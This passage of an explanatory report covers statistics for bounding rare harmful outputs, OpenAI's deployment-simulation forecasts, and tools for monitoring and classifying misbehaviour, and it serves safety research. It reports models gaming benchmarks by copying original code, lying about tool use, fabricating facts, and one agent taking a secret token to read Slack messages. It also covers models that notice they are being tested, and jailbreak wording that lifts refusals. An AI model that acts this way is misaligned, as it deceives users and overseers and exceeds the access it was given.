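Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications.

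After 300,000 tests with no harmful reply, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 1,000 harmful events. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound stays at zero when testing finds no harmful reply.

Public safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that finding no harm in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful answers. The same result on the largest test it reviewed, which had 2,100 prompts, gives a bound of about 1 in 700. It also calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

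These bounds assume that the tests are independent. If a developer sends 1,000 prompts 300 times each, it has 300,000 replies but has tried only 1,000 prompts, so it may miss a harm that depends on unusual wording. The bounds also assume that the grader detects every harmful reply. If it detects only 60% of them, the upper bound after 300,000 tests with no detected harm rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 60,000.

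The rule also shows how hard it is to measure a monitor's sensitivity in use. In the example of a million conversations, the grader missed five harmful ones among the 989,906 it did not flag, but the operator doesn't know this number. If its staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm among unflagged conversations is 1 in 1,000. That allows for about 990 missed cases, so the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 9%. To get a useful figure, the operator would have to read far more conversations or test the grader on harmful examples made for the purpose, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

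Prior knowledge can narrow the range. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors start from the belief that the new agent is probably similar, the same 167 cases give an upper bound of 0.11%. A developer could use the record of an earlier chatbot in this way, but the bound would be too low if the new training had introduced a fault.

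A cautious bound can also cause mistakes. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby in a screening programme to test positive for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder was less than 2%. With the observed false-alarm rate of zero, it was 100%. Winkler and colleagues combined the screening record with expert knowledge of the test and estimated about 5%. The upper bound was meant to be cautious, but it understated the baby's risk. An operator that uses a worst-case false-alarm rate to decide whether to investigate an alarm could make the same mistake.

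### Extrapolating from a small test

The rule of three gives the same weight to every prompt that causes no harm in testing, although some prompts come much closer to causing harm than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

1. The developer takes a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and measures the elicitation probability of each, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. A single test of that prompt would almost certainly look clean.
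2. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and plots them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line through the ten points.
4. It extends the line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, it finds the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 should exceed, and converts this back into a probability.

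The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest score follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail forms a straight line on this plot. They give reasons for expecting this in language models but don't prove it.

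Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the top 0.1% reach 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Making the prompts ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line means that the exponent shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold step, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

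The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen danger level. It also helps estimate the chance that at least one reply will be harmful if users send each prompt once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any replies.

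On average, the forecasts of the worst prompt were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, a minority must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was wrong by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. The line's forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a danger level were better, wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell curve's were wrong by a factor of thousands.

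In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key ingredient or technique appeared anywhere in them. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of 1.5. When every prompt in the small sample had an elicitation probability below 50% but one in the larger set exceeded it, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

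Accuracy over longer ranges is unknown, because the largest sets in the study were at most about 1,000 times the size of the sample. To forecast failures across a billion prompts from a test of 1,000, a developer would have to extend the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but could not check it without generating millions to billions of prompts. The line is also fitted to just ten points, so a few unusual prompts can tilt it. If the sample contains no trace of a separate cause of failure, such as a rare phrase that switches off the model's refusals, the forecast could be wrong even if the ten points lie on a perfect line.

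### Estimating the probability of a rare reply

Jones and colleagues mostly used one fixed sentence because sampling thousands of replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute. But a model can express the same harmful instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any reply that a grader judges harmful, using much less compute than such sampling.

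They first showed how much harmful compliance a test can miss if it checks only one reply per request. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random variation, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

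Angell and colleagues' more efficient method is importance sampling, which draws from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity linked to refusal, then sample its replies and use the grader to identify the harmful ones. They weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

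For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's probability of writing a harmful reply is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer draws 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably include no harmful replies.

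If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few replies with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the unsafe version write only the first few words of a reply. They use some of the requests to find the settings that give the least noisy estimates.

The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and its results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, because 10,000 samples contain few or no examples of them. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, although the researchers tested only 20 prompts for each.

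To test the effect of wording, another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, producing 7,725 prompts. Small changes in wording made large differences to the probability of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that the model Phi-4 would reply harmfully was about one in a million. For a rewrite with nearly the same meaning, it was 19%. A developer that tested only the first wording would have missed this higher risk.

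Angell and colleagues then randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts to an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as future use. They calculated how likely a larger group was to contain at least one prompt above a given danger level directly from the share of evaluation prompts above it, without fitting a line to the tail. If 1% of evaluation prompts exceed the level, for example, the chance that 200 new prompts include at least one that does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several danger levels.

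This was an easy test of forecasting, because the future set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and, with 25 versions of each request divided at random, almost every request would have appeared in both. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but provides little evidence about new requests. A fitted tail can also forecast prompts more dangerous than any in the evaluation set, which counting can't. The two methods could be combined by using Angell and colleagues' estimates as the probabilities for Jones and colleagues' line.

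Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal computations, so a company that rents its model usually can't use it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied even rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in very small language models. Its method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event requires six stages and each has a 10% chance once the previous one has occurred, its probability is one in a million. The method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might therefore choose the older method.

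### When future prompts are different

The rule of three and both forecasting methods assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts differ, but they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 has a wording that makes a model comply with a harmful request half the time. A million ordinary prompts would include ten of these and produce five harmful replies. If someone posted the wording online and 1% of all prompts copied it, a million prompts would produce 5,000. The model would not have changed, and the forecast of five may have been correct for the prompts it covered.

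Prompts from real use make a better sample than prompts that researchers invent. Jones and colleagues suggest using past prompts or a small trial release, and a developer can also replay old conversations through a new model. If the mix of prompts then changes, the developer can reweight the old results as the flu clinic did, provided the same conditions hold. Jones and colleagues also propose measuring after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. This could reveal a rising danger before the first harmful reply. In a service for users in mental distress, for example, waiting for that reply could put someone at risk.

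Developers can also search for prompts that cause harm. A search can find a dangerous wording that a random sample would miss, but Jones and colleagues note that it may also find prompts too rare to matter, or look among the wrong prompts. The search also doesn't show how often users will send the prompts it finds.

An operator can reduce some risks without knowing which prompts are dangerous by limiting how many times each user can send a prompt. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, an attacker who can send it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. A limit of ten attempts reduces that chance to 0.1%, though the operator also needs a way to stop attackers from opening new accounts.

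## Experiments: forecasting a model's behaviour before release

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on millions of real prompts. OpenAI has tried replaying such prompts before a release, a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, and then measured how often they did. The team works at OpenAI and the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment.

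### How the simulation works

1. **Sample conversations.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Search for new misbehaviour.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the taxonomy does not yet include.
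4. **Estimate rates.** The researchers add anything important that the audit found, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and count. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Measure again after release.** They run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The online shop could do this before replacing its chatbot. If the old chatbot had made a false promise after a customer's third message, the shop would delete the promise and everything after it, then have the new chatbot answer that message.

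Step 5 checks the forecast, but only by comparing one set of grader verdicts with another. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies and its grader misses half of them, both before and after release. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 50 per 100,000, so the forecast would look perfect. For rare behaviours, false alarms can also distort the figures. The team measured extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, those errors would account for over 40% of the measured rate.

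Some graders also rely on the model's chain of thought. For example, the study counts a fabricated fact when a model presents something as true even though its written reasoning indicates otherwise. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would score better without becoming more honest.

### The data and the registered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four OpenAI reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The measured rates describe only that part of ChatGPT's use, and could differ for, say, people who choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects.

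The taxonomy had 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine covered kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. None covered ordinary flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered three hypotheses:

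- The simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming no change from GPT-5.2.
- It would also do better than Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

Challenging Prompts was not designed to measure rates. OpenAI warned in GPT-5.4's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. To get a forecast from them, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category relating the three earlier models' test scores to their real rates. Three points are few for fitting a line, so this was a weak baseline for forecasting rates.

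The registration is also less strict than it sounds. The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results. After seeing the results, it found and corrected two errors in the figures for the competing forecasts.

### Forecasts of direction and rate

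A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among disallowed-content behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not register a change, and the team counted this as a miss for each of the three releases. Without extremism, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. If small changes are also included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

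The forecast rates were often close to the measured ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a real rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

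That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because common misbehaviour tends to stay common and rare misbehaviour rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. Individual categories show more of a difference:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
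|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they increased.

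Overall, it beat the no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. The study therefore gives no support to the first hypothesis (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for less than 0.05). The score for each category is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N. It measures how surprising the count would be if the forecast were right, so lower is better. Missing by a factor of two costs more for a common behaviour than for a rare one. As a result, three categories largely decided the outcome. The gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset the loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

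One of the two corrected errors affected this comparison. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. With the wrong figure, the simulation had the better average score, but the difference was not statistically convincing.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and lost mainly where rates changed little. But a developer can't identify those categories before release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed. It is more practical to select categories by their forecast change. In eight categories, the simulation forecast that GPT-5.4's rate would differ from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate moved in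 the forecast direction in five of them.

These rates don't measure how much harm the replies did. Encouraging emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, but the study has no data on what happened to the people who received those replies. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show a user becoming dependent over weeks. The team simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates, but those were still estimates of behaviour rates, not harm.

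### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in rates had to come from the replay environment. Comparing this replay with the one using GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of changes in what users were asking. The two errors multiply, so if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations halve it again, the forecast is a quarter of the true rate. They can also cancel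 out.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the forecasts would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed it, but the published forecasts predate the fix. The team therefore misjudged the model's behaviour partly because it had not reproduced the system around the model, which is easy to overlook when only the model is new.

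Changes in conversations still matter. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of drawing from a longer period.

### Whether models notice the simulation

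A forecast can also fail if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour. Replaying real conversations should make the test harder to recognise, since users wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues compared three signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or real use. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test (one that checks whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

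| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot. The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

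A model's comments about being tested are a poor guide to whether it can detect a test. The 26.8% figure pools 15 tests for scheming, and most of it comes from one large test where 44% of transcripts mentioned testing. In eight of the other tests, no transcript mentioned testing, yet the classifier identified nearly all of those transcripts as tests. The classifier's results are therefore better evidence for the simulation, because they don't depend on what the model writes about testing.

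### Agents and simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay. One task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, websites and databases, whose contents may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the leaks and deletions that the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model then saw the real and simulated continuations of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model worked without the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about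 the same as guessing, when the second model had all of it.

The judge and the tool simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and a better judge might have detected more. A replay of GPT-5.4's own tasks is stronger evidence, because it produced rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but does not compare them with what happened later.

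OpenAI has since used the method for release decisions. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Replays can be less realistic when they are used to compare two models than when they are used to forecast rates, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out.

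But the two models may not have recognised the simulation equally often. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original transcripts, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this only excludes awareness that the models wrote down. According to the same system card, Astra is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, and its chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour.

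The problem was worse in conventional tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The audit in step 3 is meant to catch problems that no existing grader covers. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have found it before release. They call this limited evidence because the test was retrospective and covered a single, relatively common behaviour.

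For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new behaviours, as the third hypothesis had predicted. The sample of 700,000 was large enough, because a behaviour at the threshold of about 3 in 100,000 would be expected to occur 20 times in it, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. If some subtle kind of manipulation is undetectable to the audit, the audit will miss it both before and after release, and the hypothesis will still appear to hold.

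OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends a million replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost five times a day. The team suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, and extreme-value forecasting could also help cover rarer behaviours. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because the old conversations predate it.

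### Measurements that outsiders can check

A developer that reports its own forecasts is also evaluating its own work. Others can rely on a behaviour rate only if the measurement meets several requirements.

The test situations should resemble real use, or vary systematically so that evaluators can see which details trigger the behaviour. Deployment simulation takes the first approach, so it gives better information about how often a behaviour occurs than about when or why. Graders need rules that match what people mean by the behaviour, and the people who write those rules need to read real transcripts to find borderline cases they would not have thought of. Evaluators should use the same procedure for every developer and over time, and change one part at a time. If a company replaces its model and its grader together, nobody can tell which replacement changed the rate. Outsiders need access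 to the transcripts and the rules so that they can identify behaviour the first evaluators missed and show whether a different rule would change the result.

OpenAI's private conversations cannot meet the last requirement, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

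*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Conversations written before any model had the habit of calculator hacking still elicited it from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as in the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, which is very unlike a long coding task. Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

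Researchers can also use public prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Replies to everyday prompts may carry some information about behaviour in serious situations, or Petri's scores may largely reflect everyday faults.

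They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better test.

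## Experiments: testing monitors and repairs

A forecast helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but someone still has to find and reduce misbehaviour after release. Researchers have tested methods for this that require very different amounts of prior knowledge. Some work without specifying a behaviour, others require a definition of it, and others require knowledge of where in the model it arises.

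### Finding behaviour that nobody has named

Commit0 tests AI coding agents by removing code from a software project and having them write it again. Its designers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, discovered this with a tool that is given no description of cheating and needs only two or more groups of transcripts, such as those of different models on the same test.

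1. The tool splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarises what each action did and why. It leaves out details such as project names, so that searches in two different projects look alike.
3. Another model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, which the tool reduces to a point on a flat map. Similar actions lie close together.
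4. At each point, the tool takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups'. A high value marks something that this group does unusually often.
5. The tool ranks the actions for a human reader. It favours high values, but also distance from actions already chosen, so that the reader doesn't see the same thing ten times.

On Commit0, the model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for looking up the project history. After the maintainers removed the history, its score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

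Zhong and colleagues measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a person would read up to and including the first real misbehaviour. They also used two tests with known problems: ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and SWE-bench, on which one model had been looking up future fixes.

| Average number of actions read | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
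|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where about 1% of actions were cheating. Commit0 was an easy case, since someone reading actions at random would have needed to read only six. A much rarer harm, such as the dangerous medicine advice in 1 of 10,000 conversations, might never form a visible cluster. The tool is also less effective for behaviour that is equally common in every group. An operator with a single chatbot could compare its current version with the previous one, but a fault present in both would not stand out.

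The count assumes that readers recognise misbehaviour when they see it. The ranking test used fixed rules to identify misbehaviour, and in the case studies the readers were the tool's own developers. Other readers might do worse. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a history lookup, it described the action as routine and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

Once a reader has named a behaviour, an automated grader can look for it, but giving the grader examples doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of four graders that were already looking for it. With false alarms limited to 5%, GPT-4.1's sensitivity rose from 36% to 44%, but that of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples drew the stronger model's attention away from other forms of cheating.

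### Classifiers for a defined harm

If a developer can define a harm, it can train a classifier to block it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from written rules that list restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote examples of both, which the team paraphrased and translated to add variety. They then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's message, and the other scores the reply again after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop it midway.

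The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product.

A later version, built only for chemical weapons, used new thresholds and many more examples of permitted content. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5% and added 23.7% to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This low refusal rate therefore comes from a different system than the strong result against human attackers. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74%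 of traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the defence needs. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the user's message. They then added an initial classifier that uses less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to this one. In the final version, the initial classifier is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its text.

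| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious failures found by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for message and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large, although some of it comes from newer models and more efficient software. The evidence of better protection is weaker. At the failure rate of the system in the third row, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. None of these rates shows how many refusals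 were mistakes, and most refusals can be mistakes when harmful requests are rare.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Developers train it on labelled examples, as they would a text classifier, so they need to define the harm but don't need a theory of why it occurs.

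Probes take little extra compute because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small language model used as a classifier needs about 8 billion. Text monitors can also need more compute as a conversation grows. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that some reread the whole conversation at every check. If such a monitor runs after each of 100 equally long messages, it reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages.

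A probe can fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short requests, but 99% of those inside very long inputs. In an input of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of the tokens averaged.

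Kramár and colleagues corrected this weakness by scoring short stretches of text and using the highest score. This probe missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. A more sensitive design missed none but flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. They could make the correction because they knew when the original probe failed, and they didn't have to pay for training on long inputs. The improved probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages.

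The researchers also tried using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only for cases where the probe's result was uncertain. This approach had a slightly lower error than using Flash for every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. Google now uses probes in Gemini.

### Measuring and changing a trait

A probe learns from labelled conversations. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which instead need only a description of a trait such as flattery. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

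Suppose a model had only two activations. In flattering replies they average (4, 1), and in candid ones (1, 2). The vector for flattery is the difference, (3, −1). To score a new reply with activations (3, 1), a researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. The average flattering reply scores 11 and the average candid one scores 1, so the new reply is closer to the flattering average. To reduce the trait, the researcher can steer the model by subtracting part of the vector from its activations while it is writing. Subtracting half the vector from (3, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5), which scores 3.

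A lower score doesn't prove that the behaviour has changed, so researchers also check the replies. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, used another model to rate the replies and recorded the steered model's decisions. The method doesn't work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure yields no vector for some traits, although a vector from a related model could work.

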